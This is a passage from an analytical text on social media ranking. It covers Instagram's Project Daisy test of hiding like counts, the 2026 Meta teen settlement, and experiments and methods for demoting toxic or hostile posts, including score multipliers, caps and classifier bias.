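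*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that now serves most of the feed's traffic. The model reads up to 1,000 posts that a member has seen and what the member did with each, then predicts whether the member will spend a long time on a new post, like it, comment on it or share it. LinkedIn combines these predictions using weights, sorts the posts and applies further "business logic" to the list. Hertel and colleagues name only actions by the viewer and don't mention a creator-side term.

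LinkedIn may still give neglected authors a bonus. Hertel and colleagues say that the feed optimizes for various actions and name only some of them, so a bonus could be part of the unspecified business logic. But they also judged the new model by what viewers did. They report that time spent rose by 2.10% and that likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%, but not how many authors got a response or posted again. These results would be the same if all the extra likes went to authors who were already popular.

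Hertel and colleagues found that the model still needed data on each post's existing popularity, because a member's own history couldn't supply it. A ranker that uses popularity to predict responses will tend to favor posts that already have many, and LinkedIn originally added its creator-side term to counteract that tendency.

In August 2026, RecurPost found that LinkedIn's help pages list "engagement others have with your posts and how recent it is" among the signals LinkedIn considers. The pages don't explain whether a lack of engagement helps or hurts a post, and LinkedIn doesn't publish the signals' weights. LinkedIn also says it wants to make engagement pods ineffective. These are groups whose members boost one another's posts.

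Facebook's public description is more informative. Meta predicts whether a viewer's interactions will encourage a Page's administrator to share more. This amounts to feedback sensitivity, though Meta doesn't use that term. It also doesn't disclose how much weight the prediction carries or whether it still uses the three-model method.

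## Instagram's test of hiding public like counts

LinkedIn and Facebook tried to change who received likes. In 2019 Instagram, which Facebook owned, tried changing who could see them.

### Why a like count matters to other people

Viewers can use a post's like count to decide whether to read it. One participant in Instagram's research said they would scroll past a meme, but might read it if it had a hundred thousand likes. Like counts also let everyone see how well an author's post did. If Maria's holiday photo gets 12 likes and her cousin's gets 300, she and their friends can see the difference, and she may decide that her next photo isn't good enough to post. In earlier internal research, 37% of teenagers said that one reason they had abandoned a post was that it wouldn't get enough likes or comments.

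People also learn from like counts how they are supposed to look. In a University of Pittsburgh article, the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley gave the example of a user who copies a peer's style of clothing after noticing that it gets more likes. She linked this kind of comparison to depressive symptoms and disordered eating, especially among girls and young women.

*Social Comparison and Facebook* surveyed 38,000 people in 18 countries and matched their answers with a month of their Facebook activity. People who often compared themselves with others saw more feedback on their friends' posts. They also had more friends and spent more time on Facebook, so the feedback counts may not have caused the comparison. One in five respondents remembered a recent post that had made them feel worse about themselves. Half of them wished they hadn't seen it, but a third felt very happy for the person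 who posted it.

To include this harm in a ranking score, a platform would have to estimate how much each additional like hurts everyone who might see the total. Hiding the total makes that estimate unnecessary. The person who posted still gets the like, and the ranker can still use it to order posts, so Instagram's test comes close to isolating the effect of showing the count. It doesn't fully isolate that effect because people gave fewer likes when they couldn't see the counts, and rankers learn from likes.

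### What Instagram hid

The change, known internally as Project Daisy, hid a post's like count from everyone except its author. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper, reconstructs the project from documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, said the idea was to "depressurize" the app and make it "less of a competition", according to Pittwire. In internal documents, employees also wrote that the project would signal that the company "cares about wellbeing".

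Instagram had already tested hiding public like counts in several countries, including Australia, Brazil and Canada, when it announced in November 2019 that it would extend the test to the United States. From November 14 to December 25, it hid the counts from 12% of its monthly users worldwide.

Revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9%). Clicks on ads fell by 0.923% (±0.295%) during the last two weeks of the test, while the number of ads people saw in their feeds hardly changed (−0.060%, ±0.189%). One possible reason for the drop in clicks is that ads also carry like counts, which can make an unfamiliar product look more trustworthy.

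| Change when Instagram hid the counts | Teenagers | All users |
|---|---|---|
| People using Instagram each day | +0.02% (±0.16) | −0.09% (±0.07) |
| Time spent | −0.19% (±0.49) | −0.29% (±0.24) |
| Likes | −1.04% (±0.40) | −1.16% (±0.32) |
| Comments | −2.67% (±1.03) | −2.13% (±0.70) |
| New follows of other accounts | −1.23% (±0.64) | −0.99% (±0.44) |
| People posting to the feed each day | −0.04% (±0.59) | −0.02% (±0.42) |

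Teenagers liked, commented and followed less, but they spent about as much time on Instagram as before. The last row shows no detectable increase in posting, which is disappointing for Project Daisy. If fear of a low count was stopping many teenagers from posting, hiding the count from their friends should have led more of them to post, but the interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.6%. They didn't detectably delete fewer posts either.

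Authors also received slightly less feedback, which could have discouraged some of them from posting. But at the rate Eckles and colleagues found on Facebook, 2% less feedback would reduce posting by only about 0.14%, so this effect is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from removing the counts.

### Which measures of well-being moved

Accounts conflict on whether the test helped teenagers. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* concludes that Project Daisy "had positive effects on their well-being". The Wall Street Journal reported that it didn't improve life for teens, in a passage that the website Screenagers reproduces. The newspaper quoted a slide that employees presented to Mark Zuckerberg in 2020: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures."

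The survey results in the Harvard paper's appendix explain most of the disagreement. The table gives the average answers from week 7, apparently on a five-point scale. Each cell shows the control group, then the group with hidden counts. An asterisk marks differences for which the appendix gives an effect size, presumably because they were statistically significant.

| Question | Younger users | Older users |
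|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel looking at your feed? | 3.52, 3.51 | 3.39, 3.37 |
| How connected did you feel to other people? | 3.28, 3.24 | 3.02, 3.02 |
| How free did you feel to express yourself? | 3.43, 3.39 | 3.43, 3.46 |
| How much did you care about the likes on your posts? | 2.92, 2.80* | 2.72, 2.63* |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64, 2.44* | 2.28, 2.17* |
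| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51, 3.34* | 3.46, 3.32* |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12, 3.30* | 3.28, 3.42* |

Younger users cared less about likes and compared them less often, but they didn't feel better when they looked at their feeds, and they felt no freer or more connected. The "positive impacts" in the Harvard paper come from the last question in the table and a similar one about other people. Both were about whether people approved of hiding counts, and those who had tried it approved more. Their approval counts in the feature's favor, but it doesn't measure how they felt.

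The slide is therefore right about overall well-being. The Journal's wording is a little too broad, since less comparison is itself an improvement for people who find it unpleasant. Even the changes in comparison were small, though. The effect sizes for younger users in week 7 were all 0.07 on a correlation scale, so the new display explained about half a percent of the variation in their answers. A later internal study estimated that Project Daisy had reduced negative social comparison, meaning comparison that makes people feel worse, by 2%.

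The survey found no change in well-being, so any average effect on younger users was probably small. About 2,700 of them in each group answered in week 7. If their answers had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for the difference was about ±0.05 points, so the survey would have detected an average improvement of 0.1. But it could have missed a benefit to a minority. In a separate survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India, at least a fifth said they experienced negative social comparison on Instagram often or very often. If Project Daisy had raised the well-being of one teenager in ten by 0.3 points and done nothing for the rest, the average would have risen by 0.03, too little for the week 7 survey to detect.

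Older users felt slightly worse about their feeds in week 3 (3.34 against 3.41), but the difference had nearly gone by week 7.

The test may also have missed part of the benefit to authors. One participant looked forward to hidden counts because "my post flop thing won't happen anymore", since nobody else would notice a flop. But friends would still notice if they could see the count, and with 12% of users in the test, many of them probably could. The documents call it a "network test", which suggests that Instagram tried to give connected people the same treatment. However, the Harvard paper also describes the surveys as part of a standard A/B test, which would have the usual problem of interference.

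The effects may also have been small because people compare more than likes. In a 2021 internal study, appearance comparison came mostly from top accounts rather than friends, and teenage girls saw five posts from top accounts for every post from a friend. Hiding like counts doesn't remove those posts from the feed. The study's researchers recommended showing people fewer celebrity posts about fashion, beauty and relationships and more posts from close friends, which would mean changing the ranker.

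### The parallel test on Facebook

Facebook also tested hiding like counts in Australia, in October 2019 and January 2020. Revenue changed by an estimated −0.23% (±2.29%), which is consistent with either a serious loss or a gain. Ad clicks fell by 0.43% (±0.31%), sessions by 0.45% (±0.28%) and posts by 1.12% (±0.75%). Most of the lost posts seem to have been reshares, which fell by 1.67% (±1.09%), while original posts did not clearly change. MSI points from reactions fell by 1.65% (±0.71%), so a team with an MSI target would have seen hiding likes as a step backward.

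According to the Harvard paper's text, teenagers with hidden counts worried less about others judging them and thought the change was good for them. The results table in its appendix shows the opposite. For example, teenagers' average answer on whether hiding counts would make Facebook better for them is 3.20 in the control column and 2.94 in the Daisy column. The column headings are probably reversed, because swapping them makes the table match everything the text reports, including that people found it harder to tell which posts were popular. With the headings swapped, teenagers' general well-being was 3.00 with hidden counts and 2.95 without, but the table doesn't indicate whether that difference is significant.

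The documents describe both tests as "90/10". If that means Facebook hid counts from 90% of Australian users, authors in both the test and control groups got nearly all the privacy of a full launch, because most of their friends couldn't see the counts on their posts. Comparing the two groups would then show how people are affected by not seeing other people's counts, but very little about how they are affected by having their own counts hidden from others.

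### From a planned launch to an optional setting

The internal research team tentatively recommended launching Project Daisy on Instagram, but called it "a judgment call" that the findings didn't strongly support. They cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" as a reason to launch. They advised against a launch on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". According to the Harvard paper, however, teenagers had responded similarly on both platforms, and Facebook could overlook them because they made up only about 5% of its users.

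Instagram was supposed to launch the change on March 3, 2020, but didn't. A later document said Instagram could either go ahead with more research and some adjustments, or block the change because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. In April 2021 Instagram began testing a choice instead. Abril (2021) reported in *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* that users could hide the counts on their own posts, hide them on everyone else's, or leave all counts visible. The setting reached all users that May, with counts visible by default.

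According to Fortune, Mosseri said some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see them, "in particular to track what's popular". The surveys support him. Hiding counts reduced how easily younger users could spot popular posts by 0.17 points, nearly as much as it reduced how often they compared likes (0.20 points).

A 2019 internal study obtained by The Wire (2021) found even stronger resistance in India, where most interviewees were "firmly against the idea of removing like counts". A 19-year-old man in Delhi compared likes to salt and said that admiring comments made him more jealous. The study included only 46 interviews across India, Mexico and the United States, but it suggests that people who dislike comparison may not want like counts removed.

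The Harvard paper describes the optional setting as a way to protect revenue while appearing to act. Revenue clearly mattered, since the company considered blocking the launch over it. But hiding counts also had small benefits and real drawbacks for users, so Instagram had a legitimate reason not to hide everyone's. That reason is weaker for teenagers, who compared likes more than older users did and whose time on Instagram didn't measurably fall. Instagram could have hidden counts for them by default and let them turn the counts back on.

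### When individual choice is not enough

Suppose 21 friends each gain 1 from displaying their own like counts, and each loses 0.1 for every other friend whose count is visible. If a setting controls only a person's own posts, anyone who uses it to hide their count gives up 1 and gets nothing back, so everyone displays their counts. Each person then gains 1 and loses 2, so they would all be better off if everyone hid their counts.

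Hiding a like count may also suggest that it is low. If five classmates' posts get 100, 60, 40, 20 and 5 likes and all five hide their counts, others will guess the average, 45, for each. The two with more than that have a reason to show their counts. The average of the remaining three is about 22, so the person with 40 does the same, and then the person with 20. Only the person with 5 likes still has a reason to hide the count, and everyone can infer that it is low. Real users are less calculating, and many never open their settings, but a teenager could reasonably worry that others will assume a hidden count is low.

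This objection is weaker because Instagram also lets users hide other people's like counts from themselves. Viewers can therefore avoid being made to feel worse by their friends' counts, even if their friends leave them public.

A single switch covers every post, so people can't hide the counts on friends' posts and keep the rest. A participant in Instagram's research didn't care how many likes a friend's skateboarding video had, but wanted to see the count on a new public one "to see how big this would get". In the example above, suppose the counts on public posts are worth 3 to each person. Someone who leaves counts on gains 3 and loses 2 from comparison with friends, which is still better than turning them all off. If Instagram hid only the friends' counts, that person would keep the full 3.

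Facebook's researchers suggested another compromise in 2019, capping the reaction counts people see on others' posts. With a cap of 100, a meme with 80,000 likes would still look popular. Friends' posts with 140 and 400 likes would show the same count, but a post with 12 would still visibly have fewer.

Neither switch affects what other people learn from the counts. If Maria turns off all the numbers she sees, her classmates still notice which photos do well and copy them, and she sees the results in her feed. Grosser, in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, adds that comment, view and follower counts remain visible and are easy substitutes for likes. He also complains that the 2021 test made the settings hard to switch and left counts visible by default, as if Instagram wanted to find that hiding them changes little. The other visible counts are a good reason to expect small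 effects from Project Daisy too, but they don't establish that Instagram designed its tests to fail.

Simply Psychology's *Fewer Likes on Social Media Linked to Lower Self-Esteem in Young Adults* summarizes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which young adults who received fewer likes than their peers reported lower self-esteem and fewer positive emotions. This is independent evidence that comparison hurts, though the experiment varied how many likes people got, not whether counts were visible. The result makes it plausible that hiding peers' counts would help. It also suggests a limit to Project Daisy, because someone who could still see that their own post got only 3 likes might feel ignored without knowing anyone else's count.

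### The states' lawsuit and the 2026 settlement

In October 2023 a group of US states sued Meta over harm to young users. Their complaint objected that Meta hadn't made Project Daisy the default for young people and alleged that the company had misrepresented why. The HackerNoon contributor metaeatsbrains (2023) reposted part of the complaint as *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement*. Filings in November 2025 made the broader accusation that Meta had found causal evidence of harm to mental health and withheld it. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). That dispute concerns Meta's products in general, so it doesn't settle what effect like counts have.

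Meta settled with the states in August 2026, shortly after the trial began. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists "a ban on displaying numbers of likes or reactions to users under 18". The ban is a strict default, since teenagers won't see the numbers on their own posts or anyone else's unless a supervising parent agrees to change the setting, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

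This goes further than Project Daisy, which let authors see their own totals, so the 2019 results are only a rough guide to its effects. It also solves the problem of the 21 friends, at least when they are all under 18, because nobody has to go first. Adults will presumably still see the counts on teenagers' posts.

The change may not have reached teenagers yet. On December 2, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the option of a feed without algorithmic ranking as the first part of the settlement to take effect. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is unlikely to see the data because the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

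Outside researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who are alike in most ways but see different versions of Instagram. But the settlement also gives the 17-year-olds a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. If they are happier, it will be hard to separate the effect of hiding like counts from the effects of less time on the app and more sleep.

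## Demoting posts for the harm they do to audiences and targets

A platform can demote a harmful post without removing it, by lowering its score so that fewer people see it. To do this well, the platform needs to know whom the post harms, and some of those people are much easier to notice than others.

### Whom a post can harm

Suppose a post in Maria's feed mocks the way her neighbor speaks. Maria may find it upsetting. If she reshares it, the people who see it then may write similar things. The neighbor may suffer most, even if she has no account and learns about the post only when a stranger imitates her in a shop.

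Platforms know most about harm to the viewer. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains how Facebook asks people which posts they want to see. A July 2020 update added that Facebook also used surveys, hidden posts and reports to predict what each person would not want to see. Most people ignore the settings platforms offer, but Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that people are much more willing to press the small X that Facebook and Instagram put on every post. Pressing it is good evidence that the viewer dislikes the post, but it can miss harm to the target, because Maria's friends who laugh at the joke won't press the X however much the joke hurts the neighbor.

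A survey can ask viewers about harm to others. Facebook has asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The answers can cover effects on later audiences and targets, but only as the viewer imagines them, and someone who enjoys a joke at another person's expense may sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

Another option is to ask the people most likely to be targets. In 2025 the advocacy groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD surveyed about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms who belonged to groups that Meta's rules protect. Most said they felt less safe after Meta loosened its policies that January, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms measure the total harm their recommenders do to at-risk groups and publish the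 results. Such measurements can show that a policy is hurting people, but they don't identify which posts to demote.

A classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, can flag an attack before anyone complains, even if the target isn't on the platform. But it only estimates what a post contains, so it may flag a rude joke between friends and miss "She walks her dog in Elm Park at seven", which contains no insult but could be more dangerous than one because it reveals where to find her.

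### Multiplying, subtracting and capping

Once a platform has flagged a post, it can multiply the score by a number below 1, subtract some points, or cap the score at a maximum. In symbols, the score $s$ becomes

$$ms,\qquad s-d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min(s,c)$$

This table shows what happens to three harmful posts, with invented settings. Assume that the ordinary posts competing with them score about 300.

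| Original score | Halved | Minus 500 | Capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | −100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 999,999,500 | 100 |

Subtracting a fixed number of points is closest to the Pigouvian adjustment. The harm to Maria's neighbor doesn't depend on how much the viewer would enjoy the joke, so the deduction shouldn't either. Halving takes 200 points from a post that scores 400 and 1,000 from one that scores 2,000, even if both hurt the neighbor equally. But to subtract the right amount, the platform has to express harm in the same units as likes and comments. If engineers later change the weights so that every score is ten times as high, a deduction of 500 has only a tenth of its earlier effect relative to the scores, while halving has the same effect as before.

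Halving a post's score fails when the score is negative, which is possible in a formula like X's. Half of −40 is −20, so the "demotion" moves the post up. A cap works at any scale of harm, but it ignores the viewer's interest above the limit, so a post that a classifier flags by mistake stays under the cap even if it is very useful.

Platforms can limit the damage from classification mistakes by scaling a post's penalty to the probability that it is harmful. If an attack would do 500 points of harm and, according to the classifier, a post has a 20% chance of being one, the platform can subtract 100 points from the post's score. Meta says it combines predictions that a post is problematic with its other predictions to set the final order, but it doesn't publish the formula.

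The same deduction can also affect people differently. A post that drops 20 places disappears for someone who reads ten posts a day, but not for someone who reads a hundred. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* criticized Facebook for not disclosing how far its demotions moved posts.

### Posts with a billion points

The last row of the table is based on a real failure. Facebook's average post scored a few hundred points, according to the internal documents that Merrill and Oremus read, and Facebook could halve a post's score if its algorithms classified the post as bad. That moved most posts well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts would stay at the top even after their scores were halved. An employee called it a "scary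 thought" that civic demotions were "not working."

Facebook would have had to halve the score 22 times to get it from a billion points to below 300. A stronger multiplier would not have fixed the original score, which was also wrong because nobody values one post three million times as much as another. When the viewer's part of the score can grow without limit, any fixed deduction for harm to other people eventually becomes too small to matter.

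Large weights made such scores more likely. Facebook wanted people to stream live video, so it let the weight on live video go as high as 600. According to an internal document, this caused the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the weight at 60. If a billion-point score had come entirely from a weight of 600, the cap would have reduced it to 100 million, still far above the score of any ordinary post, so Facebook also needed to limit the total score.

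### When a demotion works but people visit less

Facebook's "bad for the world" surveys led a team to train a model to predict which posts users would give that label, according to *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, a New York Times report. Posts that reached many people were more likely to get the label. In early tests, demoting the posts reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary quoted in the report, the results were good except for this decrease, "which motivated us to try a different approach."

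Those early tests may have overstated the long-run loss. Stray told Hendrix about a Facebook experiment that removed quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait, from some users' rankings. Those users ended up using Facebook less. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, said in the same interview that the benefit of such terms took two years to appear. Few product teams will accept a loss now for a gain in two years, especially when a new demotion may not follow the same pattern.

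### Demoting partisan hostility on X

Researchers who can't change a platform's ranker can still change what appears in a volunteer's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the details.

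A language model checked political posts for eight things, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days with normal feeds, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds. In a parallel experiment, a different group saw extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

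| Change compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party (0–100), after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The effects on emotions didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

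It's odd that a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The intervals are wide enough for this to be chance. But if the similarity is real, the harm per post isn't constant, and a ranker shouldn't give every hostile post the same penalty.

The study's preprint found that the demotion caused no significant change in time spent on X or likes. But the published version found that people with less hostile feeds spent a little less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

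The warmth measure is closer to an effect on others than most survey questions are, since members of the other party are affected by how the viewer feels about them. But it is still a self-reported attitude, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants treated anyone better.

### Hiding toxic posts changes what people write

If people copy the hostility they see, demoting a hostile post also protects those who would have read the replies and imitations. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from the treatment group if a classifier predicted that more than 30% of human annotators would call them toxic. Toxic meant rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion.

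The extension removed 7% of what treated users would have seen and made the remaining text 73% less toxic on average. It never hid anything the users wrote, yet their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, so their readers saw less toxicity too. The users may have picked up a milder tone or just had fewer insults to answer.

Toxicity in what users wrote fell 34–41% as much as toxicity in what they saw, which allows a rough estimate of how the effect would spread. If a platform made everyone's feed 10% less toxic, users would write posts that were about 4% less toxic, which would make other people's feeds less toxic in turn, and so on, for a total reduction of 15–17%. This is probably too high, because it assumes that users read only what people like them write, and much of a feed comes from professional accounts that may not copy the tone of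 what they read.

Hiding toxic posts also reduced engagement with the platforms. Treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and saw 2.3 fewer ads a day there. Facebook would lose about 65 cents per user over the six weeks, at the researchers' cited price of $6.72 per thousand ads. The users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media, so a platform that hides toxic posts may lose some of its audience to competitors that don't.

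People who engage less aren't necessarily worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again, though not merely profane ones. A ranker that learns from clicks would score the hateful posts as ones they liked.

But a later experiment casts doubt on whether hiding toxicity helps the viewer. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.003), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect.

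The treated users also felt lonelier. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that users lost touch with what people around them were arguing about. They propose labeling toxic posts instead of hiding them, or being more lenient with friends' posts than with influencers'. The drawback of leniency toward friends is that an insult from someone in the target's own circle may hurt more than one from a stranger.

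This result weakens the case for hiding toxic posts for the viewer's own good, so the case depends more on the benefit to everyone else. Under the adjusted score, hiding a post can be right even if it lowers $v_i$, provided it prevents enough harm to others. None of these experiments measured harm to the people under attack, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite separate research as strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can curb hate crimes offline.

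### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest of these browser experiments compared five rankers at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, each participant had either normal feeds or one new ranker on all three platforms. The team chose two of the rankers and selected the other three through a competition:

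- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down insults, threats and outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
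- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

The ranker that combined bridging and toxicity used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its score for a post was

$$\text{bridging}-\tfrac12\,\text{persuasion}-\tfrac12\,\text{toxicity}$$

Bridging averages six predictions: reasoning, personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Persuasion", which here means manipulative rhetoric, averages fearmongering, stereotyping and a third number that combines scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity averages four predictions: general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

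Suppose two posts about a school closure both score 0.5 for bridging, so *Uprank Bridging* would rank them equally. One is calm and scores 0.1 for persuasion and 0.02 for toxicity, so its total is 0.44. The other makes equally good points but calls the school board parasites. It scores 0.6 for persuasion and 0.7 for toxicity, so its total is −0.15.

Neither of these rankers considered what the viewer wanted to see. The platform's algorithm supplied up to 50 posts at a time, and the classifiers determined their order, except that ads and posts without text stayed in place. Posts moved by an average of 30% of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. This changes the feed much more than adding a small term for harm to an ordinary ranking score would.

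The table shows each ranker's effects compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results with p-values below 0.05.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | Reddit time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
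| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The fall in polarization was very small (95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to almost zero). Part of it was a 1.5-point drop in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which averaged about 40 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. But that study measured only warmth toward the other party, while about half of the change here seems to have come from people feeling cooler toward their own, which narrows the gap without making them warmer toward the other side.

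The evidence that people's experience got worse is statistically stronger than the evidence on polarization. The p-values are about 0.002 and 0.02, and 0.02 is less convincing in a study with ten primary outcomes. The experience index was based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or was bad for the world. Most of the index's decline came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both put posts from unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds.

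The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, news knowledge, or attitudes to political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. After the experiment on hiding toxicity, it is reassuring that *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* didn't detectably make people feel worse. They could still find the hostile posts further down, which may be why.

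The time results are harder to interpret because they probably describe only two of the five rankers. In the supplementary tables, the figures for all five rankers together are almost identical to those for the two *Uprank* rankers combined. A simple average of the five would be only +0.13 minutes for X, with −0.29 for Facebook and −0.12 for Reddit. This is probably because the other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model seems to have compared people only with others who had the same start date.

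The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says nobody knows why time spent rose on X and fell on the other two platforms. People may have moved between platforms. Every treated participant had the new ranker on all three, so someone who found Facebook duller may have opened X instead. Total time across the three fell by 0.19 minutes a day, though this wasn't significant at the 5% level. X might therefore gain nothing if it were the only platform to adopt such a ranker.

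Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because their experiment couldn't change feeds on phones and partly because people would adapt what they post. That is plausible, given how parties and publishers responded to Facebook's 2018 change, but this experiment couldn't test it. Some of the team are now building open-source rankers for Bluesky, where users can choose their own feeds.

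### Mistakes that fall on some groups more than others

Inaccurate classifiers can demote posts unfairly. Stray and colleagues dropped several of their classifiers during the project. The one for nuance mostly detected long comments, and those for profanity, flirtation and sexual content flagged too many constructive posts. Gizmodo lists an internal Facebook warning from 2021 that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because they relied on web addresses.

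Some errors affect particular groups more than others. A toxicity score predicts how annotators would label a post. If most annotators don't know a dialect, they may mistake friendly teasing for abuse, and the classifier will learn to do the same. Suppose two communities each write 10,000 posts, including 200 that attack someone. The classifier catches 180 of the attacks in each community, but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts in the first and 4% in the second.

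| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks demoted | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless posts demoted | 98 | 392 |
| Share of demoted posts that are harmless | 35% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 95.9% |

More than two-thirds of the second community's demoted posts were wrongly demoted, even though both accuracy figures seem good. The people who wrote those posts get fewer replies, and some may stop posting. If the second community is also a frequent target of abuse, the demotion harms the people it is supposed to protect.

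A platform can measure false alarms separately for each dialect and set stricter thresholds where false alarms are common. This requires annotators who know the dialect. Demotions based on how a post spreads, like those Facebook planned to test in countries at risk of violence, don't depend on interpreting its language, so they avoid dialect errors. According to *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, they had also caught more potentially dangerous content in crises than any other method. But they also slow the spread of useful posts, such as a flood warning that strangers are passing along. Facebook planned to measure the effect on "essential content" as well as on harmful posts.

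### Justified anger

Some harm to a target is deserved, or at least worth it. A post accusing a mayor of taking bribes may distress the mayor, and its readers may be right to be furious. Facebook's staff argued about this when they considered giving angry reactions less weight. According to Merrill and Oremus, one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

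Jigsaw's classifier for moral outrage detects anger at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, and most complaints from victims of abuse fit that description. In the combined ranker, however, outrage had a small weight. It could lower a post's score by at most 1/18 of a point, while a personal story could raise it by 1/6. A worker's angry post about being injured at an unsafe factory could therefore still rank well. An angry post sharing an inspection report about the same factory gets no increase for a personal story, although the report may be better evidence.

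Penalizing threats and attacks on identity, but not anger, would be fairer to protesters than penalizing all three. It would also miss some harm, because a campaign against an innocent person can consist entirely of sincere, polite outrage. If posts accuse a mayor of taking bribes, for example, no classifier can tell from their wording alone whether the accusation is true.

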